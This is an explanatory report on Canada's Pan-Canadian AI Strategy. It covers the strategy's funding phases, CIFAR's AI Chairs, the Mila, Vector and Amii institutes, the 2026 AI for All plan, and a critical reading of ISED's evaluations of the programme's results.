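# The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy: CIFAR, Mila, Vector and Amii

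## What is the strategy, and how has it changed since 2017?

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a federal programme that funds artificial intelligence (AI) research in Canada and, since 2021, has also funded efforts to turn that research into products. It was the world's first national AI strategy. The government launched it in 2017 with $125 million (sums are in Canadian dollars unless otherwise noted) for a first phase that ran to 2022. The second phase began with the 2021 budget, which added $443.8 million, and runs to 2031.

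Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and research, oversees the strategy. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the part that pays for university researchers and supports three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. In June 2026 the government published a much wider plan, AI for All, which builds on the older programme and has replaced it as the national strategy.

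### CIFAR before the strategy

CIFAR is an independent non-profit. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, John Leyerle, a dean at the University of Toronto, began campaigning for a Canadian centre of advanced research in 1978, and the campaign led to CIFAR's opening in 1982. CIFAR usually picks a hard question, brings researchers from several fields and countries together for five-year terms, and pays for their meetings and some of their work. The federal granting councils pay most of the cost of the research itself. Their combined budget in 2020–21 was about 100 times CIFAR's, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* (2022).

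CIFAR's first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society, started in 1983. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joined it in 1987, when he moved from the United States to the University of Toronto. Hinton has told CIFAR that he moved that year, partly because he was offered a fellowship. Some accounts, such as *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* (Smith, 2017), instead put him at the centre of the group from 1983.

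Hinton worked on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most AI researchers of the time thought they were a dead end. In *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022), Foteini Agrafioti, who headed the Royal Bank of Canada's AI lab, recalled that using the term "neural networks" in an academic paper could end a career.

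In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and several colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. The programme began running a summer school in 2005 with 28 students, and more than 2,700 people have since attended (Sandusky 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton, Bengio and another member, Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for developing deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

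It is hard to say how much credit CIFAR deserves for this, because the story comes largely from CIFAR and a federal granting council was also funding Hinton. But CIFAR did back the work for two decades while it was unfashionable, and that record made it the natural choice to run a national programme in 2017.

### Why 2017, and why three cities

By then neural networks had become popular, because faster computers and larger datasets had made them work, and American companies went looking for people who understood them. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company that Hinton had founded with two graduate students. Agrafioti described what followed as an exodus of professors and students to the United States.

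People inside the field told similar stories. Cameron Schuler, then executive director of Amii, told Smith that the institute had trained students for 15 years without having places for them to go in Canada. Doina Precup of McGill University said that three years earlier she would not have advised her own PhD graduates to look for research jobs in the country. Jordan Jacobs, one of Vector's founders, put demand at up to 5,000 people against 500 graduates a year, in Research Money's *Vector Institute aims to play key role*. All of them spoke for organizations that stood to gain from public money or had just received it. It is plausible that graduates were leaving Canada, but none of these figures measures how many did.

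University administrators and company executives lobbied for a response, and in 2016 a group that included Hinton advised CIFAR and the government on what it should look like. David McFarlane, then policy director to the innovation minister, recalled that the proposal was easy to back. He told Hemmadi that the awkward part was deciding where the money should go, because several regions were lobbying for it.

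The government chose three hubs, each with a pioneer of the field as its senior scientist: Bengio at Mila, Hinton at Vector and Richard Sutton at Amii. Montreal and Toronto were strong in deep learning, and Edmonton was the home of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The choice followed these strengths, though it also spread the money across three provinces.

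The $125 million was less than half of the public money behind Canadian AI, because those provinces and other federal funds were also paying. Quebec committed $100 million to AI in Montreal, and Ontario committed $50 million to Vector. Ontario later added $30 million to train master's students (Voinigescu, 2018, *The Leading Edge*). A separate federal research fund had already given $93.6 million to three Montreal institutions in 2016.

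CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page from 2018, lists four goals for phase one:

1. to increase the number of outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates in Canada;
2. to build connected centres of scientific excellence in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto;
3. to lead international thinking on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI;
4. to support a national community of AI researchers.

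According to Mann (2018), in *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*, CIFAR set aside $86.5 million of the $125 million budget for the first goal, recruiting and keeping researchers. The main way of doing this was the Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a renewable five-year position for a researcher attached to one of the institutes, with 50 chairs planned. The third goal became the AI & Society program, a series of workshops, policy labs and reports.

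The strategy had a business aim from the start. *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the Department of Finance Canada news release that accompanied Vector's launch, said the strategy would make Canada a leading destination for companies investing in AI. Phase one was based on the assumption that researchers had to come before business investment.

### The turn to commercialization

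Some Canadian executives disputed that assumption. Louis Têtu, who ran the software company Coveo, complained that too much of the return on publicly funded research went to foreign firms, citing a McGill professor whom Facebook had hired to lead its Montreal lab. Garth Gibson, Vector's chief executive, answered that Canadian companies had not known what to do with the research, but foreign companies had. In February 2020 a working group of the government's AI advisory council called for direct support for commercialization, and the April 2021 budget provided it.

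The Government of Canada launched phase two in June 2022 with the stated aim of connecting talent and research to commercialization (Government of Canada, 2022). The breakdown of the $443.8 million below uses amounts from ISED's 2022 evaluation and terms from the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page and Digital Watch's *Canada to renew AI strategy*.

| Purpose | Amount | Term |
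|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's AI work, including the AI Chairs | $162.2 million | Ten years |
| CIFAR's research programmes outside the strategy's AI work | $48 million | Five years in the budget, ten in later official figures |
| The institutes, for helping firms develop and use AI | $60 million | Five years, to March 2026 |
| Computing capacity for AI researchers | $40 million | Five years, to March 2027 |
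| Industry clusters | $125 million | Five years |
| AI standards | $8.6 million | Five years, to March 2026 |

The clusters are federally backed industry groupings, such as Scale AI, that help companies bring new technology to market. Together with the institutes' business programmes, they received $185 million, or 42 percent of the total. CIFAR's AI work received 37 percent, so nearly two-thirds of the new money went to purposes other than research talent. However, the computing money and CIFAR's other programmes also serve researchers, and with those included, research still received a little over half.

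CIFAR's yearly budget for AI fell by about a third between the two phases, from $25 million ($125 million over five years) to about $16 million ($162.2 million over ten). The drop in the money CIFAR received was smaller, because phase one started slowly. CIFAR's revenue from the strategy was $87,000 in 2017, $5.7 million in 2018, more than $20 million in each of the next two years and $15.7 million in 2021. ISED's evaluators put the average at $16.5 million a year, almost exactly the phase two rate. The fairest comparison is probably with 2019 and 2020, when the programme was fully running, and the phase two rate is about a quarter lower than CIFAR's revenue in those years.

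CIFAR's final allotment was also slightly below the budget figures. *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Sandusky, 2022) puts it at up to $208 million for both kinds of work, including about $160 million for AI.

The 2024 Fall Economic Statement, a mid-year budget update, then added $174 million, none of it for research talent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the AI minister to use in Parliament, lists $150 million over three years for the clusters and $24 million for the institutes' commercialization work. (The note gives the period for the $24 million as two years, but the government's programme page gives it as three.) The new money raised commercialization's share of phase two to 58 percent, while CIFAR's AI work accounts for 26 percent. The government puts the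 total for both phases at about $742 million.

### From renewal request to AI for All

In July 2025 CIFAR and the institutes asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, for $434 million more. Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, obtained the proposal through an access to information request. It had four parts:

- $186 million to extend the AI Chairs through 2036;
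- $108 million to renew the institutes' commercialization programmes;
- $75 million for a fund to invest in companies founded by scientists;
- $65 million for administration and operations.

The applicants argued that foreign universities and companies were hiring away Canada's professors, and named people who had left for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. They also warned that Canada would have no means of recruiting more AI talent after March 2026, although the ten-year allocation for recruitment had five years left. Presumably the remaining money was already committed to existing Chairs. The applicants were seeking money for themselves, and the departures they named are evidence that poaching happened but not of how common it was.

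The government did not grant the request in its November 2025 budget. Solomon had decided to rewrite the whole strategy instead, two years before its scheduled renewal. In October 2025, ISED opened a 30-day public consultation and appointed a task force of experts to consult their peers and report within the same month.

The legal scholar Scassa sets out objections to the haste in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. A short deadline favours people with time and staff, and makes it hard for small businesses and civil society groups to take part. The task force at first had no Black member, despite the evidence of bias in AI systems, and the government added a law student only after Black scholars protested. Civil society organizations had no seats either. They called the online survey slanted, boycotted the consultation and set up a People's Consultation that took submissions until March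 2026. ISED kept the public deadline but did not publish the task force's reports until early February.

More than 11,000 submissions still arrived, and ISED described the consultation as the largest in its history. The department disclosed that it had used language models to sort the answers. It also published the raw data, which allowed the law professor Michael Geist to run the task force reports through two other models and argue that ISED's summary had understated real disagreement. Respondents repeatedly asked for regulation, but ISED's conclusions stressed certification, audits and AI literacy. Scassa objects that without a binding framework, these measures are close to self-regulation.

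The new strategy was due in the first quarter of 2026 but came out on 4 June. *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (Riehl, 2026) describes a plan mainly about adoption and growth. Its largest items are $700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing, $500 million for regional AI programmes and $500 million for a fund that can take stakes in Canadian technology companies. The federal AI safety institute, CAISI, gets another $50 million.

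The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) contains two commitments for the institutes. It commits $130 million to commercialization programmes, which is about 6 percent of the plan's total and more than the $108 million the institutes had requested for that purpose. It also promises to increase the number of AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200, but the section on research talent gives no cost or date for this, so it cannot be compared with the $186 million request. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* gives the starting number as 143, which would mean fewer than 60 new Chairs instead of about 70.

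Universities and investors were pleased. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed the growth in Chairs. Robert Asselin, who speaks for 15 large research universities, said the plan built further on Canada's strengths. Solomon's team had consulted him on the draft. But Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details" in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026), and Riehl found little on how the government would regulate AI or protect privacy.

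The Pan-Canadian strategy continues as a funding programme. In August 2026 the Government of Canada still listed phase two as running to 2031, and the new plan, AI for All, expands the AI Chairs and the institutes without replacing them. But most of phase two's funding ends sooner. The original money for standards and for the institutes' business programmes ran out in March 2026, and the money for computing and the clusters' top-up end a year later. Of the large allotments, only CIFAR's runs to 2031. Unless new money extends the others, the strategy will again be roughly what it was in 2017, a programme for researchers, while AI for All covers the commercial side.

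## How does the money reach researchers, and what do the institutes do?

ISED funds researchers indirectly, through contribution agreements with the organizations that run the programmes. These contracts limit what a recipient may spend a grant on. CIFAR runs the research and talent programmes and has its own funding agreements with Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii. The institutes use most of this money to support university professors, who spend it on students, equipment and their own pay.

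CIFAR passed 93 percent of the phase-one funds to the institutes and kept 7 percent for administration, coordination and the AI & Society program, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's 2022 evaluation. If the same split held for the whole $125 million, CIFAR kept just under $9 million and the institutes received about $116 million. The $86.5 million reserved for the AI Chairs was 69 percent of the budget, which would have left the institutes roughly $30 million for everything else.

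Phase two added a second route that bypasses CIFAR. Each institute has an agreement directly with ISED, worth up to $20 million over five years, to help companies develop and use AI. ISED allows the institutes to spend up to 15 percent of this money on operations and maintenance, and ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) puts the shares at 15 percent for Amii, 14 for Vector and 12 for Mila. The evaluators found that recipients had largely met their reporting requirements, though high staff turnover at ISED made the agreements harder to manage.

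Researchers without a Chair can apply to CIFAR for a Catalyst Grant, which gives short-term support to new collaborations. The recipients in ISED's case study had to work with a Chair and with people at other institutions. One recipient was building a system to classify gravitational-wave signals in real time. The recipients told the evaluators that approval was quick and required little paperwork. CIFAR also runs training for students, including a summer school on deep learning and reinforcement learning that drew 1,200 applicants for 300 places in 2020.

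### The AI Chairs

Only an institute can nominate a Chair, and CIFAR approves the nominations. Under the rules on CIFAR's 2018 web page, a university that wanted to propose a professor had to contact CIFAR, which put it in touch with the appropriate institute. Nominees had to be leaders in their field or, if they were early in their careers, show the potential to become leaders. Their research also had to fit the institute's priorities. The institutes therefore have a lot of control over what kinds of AI research the programme supports, since a good researcher whose subject interests none of them cannot be nominated.

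Chairs are university professors, and the award supplements their salaries and other grants. CIFAR's agreements with the institutes allow four kinds of spending: graduate students, a salary supplement for the Chair, administration, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED's evaluators reviewed one institute's accounts from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42 percent had gone to graduate students' pay and training and 40 percent to salary supplements. The other two institutes may have divided the money differently. The large share for salary supplements is consistent with the programme's aim of stopping companies and foreign universities from hiring the professors away.

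Two rough estimates of the average award are possible:

- **Phase one:** $86.5 million divided among the 105 Chairs active in March 2021 is about $820,000 each, or $165,000 a year over five years.
- **May 2026:** Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, gives $24 million for 42 Chairs, which is about $570,000 each, or $115,000 a year.

The first figure may be too high, because the phase one budget for Chairs also covered training for other students at the institutes. The second may be unusual, because CIFAR was spending the last of its allocation. Applying the one institute's split to both figures gives an estimate of $45,000 to $70,000 a year per Chair for students, and about the same for the salary supplement.

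These sums are modest by the standards of federal research chairs. A Canada Excellence Research Chair, which the federal granting councils award in many fields, comes with $10 million over seven years, or about ten times as much per year. Most AI Chairs need other grants to run a laboratory, and 84 percent of those who answered ISED's 2022 survey question also had money from the granting councils. The original plan for 50 Chairs would have allowed larger awards of about $1.7 million each, but CIFAR appointed more than twice that number.

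The table takes the first cohort from Strome (2019), in *Annual Report of the CIFAR Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*; the yearly counts from ISED's two evaluations; and the 2026 total from Davidson.

| Date | Number of AI Chairs |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | 29 |
| 2018–19 | 43 |
| 2019–20 | 80 |
| 2020–21 | 105 |
| 2021–22 | 113 |
| 2022–23 | 121 |
| 2023–24 | 129 |
| May 2026 | 143 |
| Planned under AI for All | Nearly 200 |

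The programme grew quickly until 2021 and has added about eight Chairs a year since. Of the 105 Chairs in March 2021, CIFAR counted 55 as recruited to Canada and 50 as retained, meaning that the award was supposed to keep them in the country.

Of the 42 awards made in May 2026, 32 went to Amii and five each went to Mila and Vector. Davidson's list contains 22 new Chairs and 20 renewals, but BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* gives 20 new Chairs and 22 renewals. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* that the awards used up the last of CIFAR's $162.2 million. Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told him that every current Chair has funding until at least March 2027.

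Adding more Chairs therefore depends on new money, as does renewing the 101 Chairs who were not in the May batch. At that batch's average award, 57 more Chairs would cost about $33 million for one term, and renewing the other 101 would cost about $58 million. AI for All would need roughly $90 million to reach 200 Chairs and keep them for five years, assuming that CIFAR does not raise the awards to compete with other employers.

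Chairs may also work for companies. People ISED interviewed for the 2022 evaluation said this freedom was one reason researchers came to Canada or stayed. CIFAR's online directory lists a company affiliation for at least 13 Chairs, including Roger Grosse (Anthropic), Sanja Fidler (NVIDIA), Joelle Pineau (Cohere) and Doina Precup (DeepMind). Some entries are out of date. Michael Bowling's still includes DeepMind, although the company has closed the Edmonton office he helped lead.

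Chairs can start companies too. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, whose Chair CIFAR renewed in May, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to build self-improving AI. Investors valued it at US$4 billion in its first funding round.

Joint posts are probably a reasonable compromise. The strategy cannot match what large companies pay, and a professor who spends part of the week at one of them still teaches and supervises students in Canada. But public money also supplements the pay of people who work for foreign firms, which is close to what Louis Têtu complained about before phase two. The directory does not show how these Chairs divide their time, so it is hard to judge how much the universities gain.

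### Mila, Vector and Amii

The three institutes share a basic mandate to do research, train students and work with industry, but they differ in their research strengths and how they work with companies. The table below uses CIFAR's directory for the universities and ISED's two evaluations for the numbers.

| | Mila | Vector Institute | Amii |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Montreal | Toronto | Edmonton |
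| Main universities | Université de Montréal, McGill | Toronto, Waterloo | Alberta |
| Senior scientist at the launch | Yoshua Bengio | Geoffrey Hinton | Richard Sutton |
| Main research strength | Deep learning | Deep learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Peer-reviewed papers, 2020–21 | 410 | 293 | 177 |
| Industry partners surveyed for the 2025 evaluation | 228 | 112 | 334 |
| Non-federal share of revenue | 53% | 52% | 47% |

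Mila published the most papers in 2020–21, but the counts are old and come from the Chairs' own reports, so they are only a rough guide to size. Amii listed the most industry partners in the later survey. By 2023–24 the institutes had a combined 360 active research teams, about twice as many as two years earlier.

Valérie Pisano is Mila's chief executive and Hugo Larochelle, who holds a Chair, is its scientific director. Bengio also still has a Chair there. Mila has Chairs at its two main universities and at Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal and Université Laval. It offers companies workshops, advice and joint projects with its researchers, and houses start-ups. In 2020–21 it had 46 member start-ups, 16 of which had begun at Mila.

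Vector's Chairs work mostly in Ontario, but several are at the University of British Columbia. Some also have posts at Toronto hospitals, including the Hospital for Sick Children. Vector runs courses for groups of companies, teaches firms about intellectual property and gives them Google Cloud credits. One company in ISED's case studies deployed 24 AI applications after Vector trained and mentored its staff.

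Amii is older than the strategy, and Alberta has funded it since 2002. The Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* (2026) reports that it has more than 500 active researchers, including 71 fellows and Chairs. Cam Linke is its chief executive. Sutton, now its chief scientific adviser, shared the 2024 Turing Award. Amii assigns students to help companies apply AI, and offers coaching and a programme called Machine Learning Explorations.

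Amii has recently been recruiting outside computer science. It announced $30 million for 20 new faculty at the University of Alberta who could bring AI into other disciplines, and the search ended with 25 hires. This hiring probably explains why Amii received so many of the last Chairs. The new appointments include a biologist, Russell Dinnage, and a cognitive scientist, Erin Grant. Linke told Hemmadi that people with "a foot in two different domains" would be central to AI's impact.

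All three institutes also run public training, which reached 37,000 to 47,000 people a year from 2022–23 to 2024–25. These totals include open online courses, so many participants may have had little contact with an institute. More intensive help is scarcer, and ISED's interviewees said that small and medium-sized companies wanted more of it than the institutes could provide.

### Provincial money and the Venture Scientist Fund

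About half of the institutes' revenue comes from provinces, industry partners and fees for services. ISED set a target of 50 percent, which Mila and Vector slightly exceeded and Amii narrowly missed.

Amii's share should rise, because in July 2026 Alberta committed $50 million to it over five years, or $10 million a year. The province had previously invested about $100 million since 2002, an average of roughly $4 million a year. ISED's agreement for business programmes was also worth at most $4 million a year.

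Alberta wants the money spent mainly on putting AI to use. Five ministries are contributing. The technology and advanced education ministries are giving $15 million each, the social services ministry is giving $10 million, and the ministries for primary health care and for schools and childcare are giving $5 million each.

In return, the province expects better screening for disease, faster public services and more AI training for workers. It also wants companies to own and commercialize any resulting intellectual property in Alberta, and plans to use a new provincial office to ensure this. The federal terms for Chairs are different, since Chairs can use their awards for basic research.

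Private donors have even narrower aims. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave Amii $5 million to bring AI into courses at 25 universities and colleges, according to University Affairs. The programme involves 125,000 students.

Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital recently launched the Venture Scientist Fund, a venture capital fund that will invest in start-ups from any of the three institutes. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports that it aims to raise US$100 million and back at least 55 companies, an average of at most about US$1.8 million each. In 2025, CIFAR and the institutes had sought federal money for a similar fund.

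The US$100 million is a target, and McLauchlan does not report how much the fund has raised. If it succeeds, it will give professors and students who want to start companies the investment that the other programmes do not provide. A Chair's award pays for research, and the business programmes offer advice and training. Many Canadian start-ups have found investors in the United States and moved there.

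### The AI & Society program

The AI & Society program, which deals with the social, legal and ethical effects of AI, had little money. Its budget came out of CIFAR's 7 percent, so if that share held, the program must have cost less than $9 million over phase one.

The program had four parts. Workshops brought together experts from different fields to discuss subjects such as medical ethics, climate change and inequality. AI Futures Policy Labs introduced people who work on public policy to the questions that new AI systems would raise for them. CIFAR also published two reports comparing national AI strategies. The fourth part, the Solution Networks, consists of international teams that design and test ways to use and govern AI responsibly.

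In September 2020, CIFAR and the International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in developing countries, issued a call for proposals for the first Solution Network. In 2021 CIFAR announced the winning project, which would study whether data platforms that use AI could increase economic opportunities for women working in agriculture in India. The plan was to work with non-governmental organizations and run pilots. ISED's evaluation, published in May 2022, was too early to include results and describes only the project's aim.

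Between 2017 and March 2021 the program held 22 events, 12 of them in Canada, eight in the United States, Britain and France, and two online. Each year from 2018–19 on, between 84 and 89 percent of participants said the event had exposed them to new ideas, against a target of 75 percent.

That is a low bar, because an official who heard something new and never used it would count as a success. An expert who already knew the material but later changed a policy because of someone they met would count as a failure. At events for its other research programmes, CIFAR more usefully asked whether people planned to use the new ideas in their work, though someone would still have to follow up to find out whether they had.

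CIFAR now does this work through different programmes, including the Solution Networks and AI Insights for Policymakers, according to its web page *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, last updated in late 2025. AI Insights for Policymakers arranges meetings between scientists and policymakers, much as the policy labs did. The newest Solution Networks, on fake evidence in courts and on AI that handles some languages and dialects badly, are part of CIFAR's separately funded safety programme.

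The institutes also ran between 14 and 25 collaborative projects a year on the social implications of AI in 2022–23 and 2023–24, when their target was two. One of Amii's new Chairs, Blair Attard-Frost, is best known for contributions to Canadian debates on AI policy. CIFAR staff told ISED's evaluators that responsible AI required more international work than had been anticipated for phase two, and that CIFAR was covering the cost from its own budget.

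## What has the strategy achieved, and how good is the evidence?

Canada has more AI researchers and students than it did in 2017, and the strategy has paid for many of them. It is less clear how much of the growth would have happened anyway, or how much Canadian companies have gained. Most of the evidence comes from two evaluations by ISED, which also funds the programme, and both rely heavily on people who received the money.

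### How ISED evaluated the programme

In the first evaluation, released in May 2022, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reviewed all its funding to CIFAR from April 2016 to March 2021, including the AI strategy. The evaluators interviewed 31 people, did five case studies and received 219 survey responses, a response rate of 30 percent. Only 52 of these came from AI Chairs.

The evaluators acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Many of the people they interviewed ran the programme or benefited from it. CIFAR's performance data came from researchers' own reports, which included unusually high values and counted some work twice. The evaluators had planned to survey students, but had contact details for only one small group of early-career researchers.

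The second evaluation covers November 2020 to March 2025. Its cover date is January 2025, but ISED must have finished it later, because it contains data for the whole of the 2024–25 fiscal year. In its June 2025 evaluation plan, ISED (2025) still listed the work as under way, and on its web page of evaluations ISED files the result under 2025–26. The evidence consisted of program data, a review of documents and literature, and the following:

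- 38 interviews, of which 15 were with AI Chairs and scientific advisers, 14 with executives and board members of funded organizations, six with ISED managers and three with members of a CIFAR programme committee;
- four case studies, chosen in consultation with people involved in the strategy;
- a survey that 72 of 120 AI Chairs answered;
- surveys of the institutes' industry partners, answered by 68 of 228 at Mila, 34 of 112 at Vector and 67 of 334 at Amii;
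- a survey of companies leading cluster projects, answered by 34 of 61.

Everyone the evaluators interviewed ran the programme, advised it or received money from it. Only a quarter of the industry partners surveyed replied, and Vector conducted its own survey. Companies that benefited from an institute were probably more likely to reply, so the reported business results may be too favourable.

### Researchers and students

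The number of Chairs is the most direct result, since the programme pays for them. ISED counted 129 in 2023–24, against a target of 135 by March 2026. CIFAR may have missed the target. There were 143 Chairs in May 2026, but at least 20 of them were new that month, which suggests there were a little over 120 at the deadline.

The universities have also hired more AI faculty. Richard Sutton told Hemmadi that the University of Alberta's core AI faculty had grown from about 10 to 35 in five years.

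Institute members supervised 1,431 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2020–21, up from 504 in 2017–18. Some of this increase may come from professors joining the institutes, which adds their existing students to the total. The number of chairs' students who finished their degrees also rose, from 254 in 2022–23 to 310 in 2023–24, against a target of 160.

It is harder to establish whether the Chairs would have left Canada without the award. In the second survey, 61 percent said they had considered a research position abroad, compared with 75 percent in the first. This suggests that the Chairs had other options, but considering a job is much weaker evidence of that than having an offer. The surveys also left out anyone who turned down a Chair and went abroad, so they cannot show the programme's success rate.

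Forty-two percent of Chairs said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's funding. About half said it would have gone ahead but with a different scope, quality or timing. Most Chairs also have grants from the federal granting councils, so some of the 42 percent may have been thinking of a particular project and not their whole research programme. Even so, flexible money for students plausibly made a difference. Eighty-five percent of Chairs mentioned the freedom to recruit researchers and students, more than mentioned any other benefit.

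### International rankings

Canada's rank depends on the measure used. The first four rows of the table come from the second ISED evaluation, and the rest come from *The State of AI in Canada* (2026) by Maxime Cohen, a McGill professor and associate member of Mila.

| Measure | What it counts | Canada's result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulson Institute | Share of the world's top 0.5% of AI researchers | 10% in 2019, 3% in 2022 |
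| Tortoise Global AI Index | Investment, innovation and use of AI | 3rd in the G7, 2023–24 |
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Index | 42 indicators of research, economic activity and social impact | 3rd, 2023–24 |
| AI papers per person | Volume of research | 2nd in the world, 2024 |
| Highly cited AI papers | Influential research | Top five in the world, 2023 |
| Growth in AI talent concentration | How fast AI workers' share of the workforce is rising | 1st in the G7, 2022 |
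| AI computing capacity | Share of the world total | 0.7%, lowest in the G7, late 2023 |

Canada's share of elite AI researchers fell from 10 percent to 3 percent, and its rank fell from second to sixth in three years. This is the most worrying result for a programme designed to attract such researchers. The evaluators say Canada kept adding AI researchers but other countries added them faster. That may be true of researchers in general, but Canada's elite share could have fallen this far without any loss of people only if the worldwide number of elite researchers had more than tripled. The evaluation gives no figures for this. The elite group is also small, so a few departures could change Canada's share noticeably.

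ISED had set targets for two of the rankings. Canada met the easier one, placing at least fourth in the G7 on the Tortoise index. It missed the target of second place on Stanford's index, which the evaluators blamed on slow adoption and commercialization. They say Canada dropped to third, but it is not clear from where. According to the first evaluation, Canada was already third in the G7 on Stanford's 2021 ranking, and fifth in the world behind the United States, China, India and Britain.

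Together, the rankings suggest that Canada publishes a lot of good research and has a growing AI workforce, but has lost ground at the very top and has little computing power. They are poor measures of the strategy because they also depend on private investment and on what other countries do. According to Cohen, private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 came to US$15 billion in Canada and US$471 billion in the United States. A programme costing tens of millions of dollars a year could not have closed that gap.

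### Results for business

The institutes' industry partners were mostly positive. In the second evaluation's surveys, 53 percent said they had built at least one new AI solution after working with an institute, and 28 percent said they had improved an existing one. In addition, 26 percent reported creating intellectual property and 6 percent reported licensing it.

Partners reported fewer benefits when asked about more concrete outcomes. Eighty-six percent said the institutes had helped their growth and competitiveness, and 58 percent reported moderate or significant productivity gains, but only 14 percent reported lower costs, 12 percent higher revenue and 4 percent higher profit. For now, the evidence mainly shows that companies learned and built things. Financial results may come later, since some of these companies were at an early stage and the institutes concentrate on training and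 prototypes.

The institutes' own figures are higher than the survey's. Amii reported that 100 percent of its partners had new or improved products, services or processes in 2024–25. In the survey, at most 44 of the 67 responding Amii partners reported a new or improved AI solution. The questions were worded differently, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about results the institutes collect themselves.

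The clusters, which received twice as much money as the institutes' business programmes, started slowly. By March 2024 they had disbursed about $21 million, compared with $48 million in their funding agreements. Project reports forecast 562 new jobs by 2025–26, but the evaluators extrapolated from their survey and estimated only 162 so far. Of the companies that answered the survey, 87 percent had developed new or improved AI products, processes or services.

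Meanwhile, most Canadian businesses were not using AI. *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, by the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, puts adoption at just under 4 percent of firms in 2021 and nearly 7 percent in 2023. ISED gives 4.7 percent for 2024, which placed Canada 28th in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AI for All, which the government wrote partly in response to weak adoption, gives 12 percent for the year to mid-2025, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. All of these figures are low, though they evidently come from different measures, since adoption is unlikely to have fallen between 2023 and 2024.

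However, national adoption is not a fair test of the institutes, because they had 713 partners in 2024–25 in a country with more than a million businesses. Most firms that do not use AI told researchers they had no use for it, which the Dais attributes to managers knowing too little about the technology. An institute that helps companies already interested in AI will not reach these firms.

The benefit of AI adoption is also uncertain. The Dais studied Canadian firms that had adopted AI between 2020 and 2022 and found no short-term productivity gains. This was before generative AI became common, but the Dais reports that more recent research on generative AI reached the same conclusion. These findings are a reason for caution about the productivity improvements that 58 percent of institute partners reported.

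### The computing project

The clearest failure was in computing. The strategy set aside $40 million for the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE), which was meant to give AI researchers their own computing capacity so they would not have to compete with scientists in other fields. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which manages shared research computers, was to buy three systems for PAICE.

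The Alliance planned to choose the systems by the spring of 2023 but was 21 months late. Preparing the data centres took 18 to 24 months longer than planned, and hiring staff took an extra year. The Alliance spent nothing on the project in 2022–23 and $1.2 million in 2023–24, or about 3 percent of the budget in two years.

The evaluators found several causes. Many organizations had a say in the purchases, the equipment was hard to get, and the parties had to agree on how to divide the processors among researchers. The institutes wanted quick access, while ISED and the Alliance wanted a process that was fair to the whole country. Institute staff said nobody had told them clearly in advance how long approvals would take.

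The project stalled just as large language models were pushing up demand for computing. PAICE was supposed to be a stopgap, but the Alliance had not yet chosen the machines when the government announced a much larger successor, $2 billion for AI computing, in its 2024 budget. People interviewed for the evaluation said that the new money had not produced any computers yet either.

PAICE is also the part of the evaluation that needs the least interpretation, because the evaluators could compare planned dates with actual ones and did not have to rely on reported satisfaction.

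### How much credit does the strategy deserve?

The strategy beat most of its targets on paper, but many were too low for that to mean much. The table compares several phase two targets with early counts from ISED's two evaluations.

| Measure | Early count | Target | Latest count in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chairs | 105 (March 2021) | 135 | 129 (2023–24) |
| Peer-reviewed papers a year | 880 (2020–21) | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 |
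| Active partnerships | 314 (2021–22) | 250 | 357 (2023–24) |
| Research teams | 175 (2021–22) | 150 | 360 (2023–24) |
| Graduates supervised by Chairs | 254 (2022–23) | 160 | 310 (2023–24) |

Every early count except the number of Chairs was already above its target. Phase one had the same problem. Its target was 46 partnerships by March 2020, but there were 52 in the first year. CIFAR's target for international policy consultations by Chairs was five, but the Chairs reported 118.

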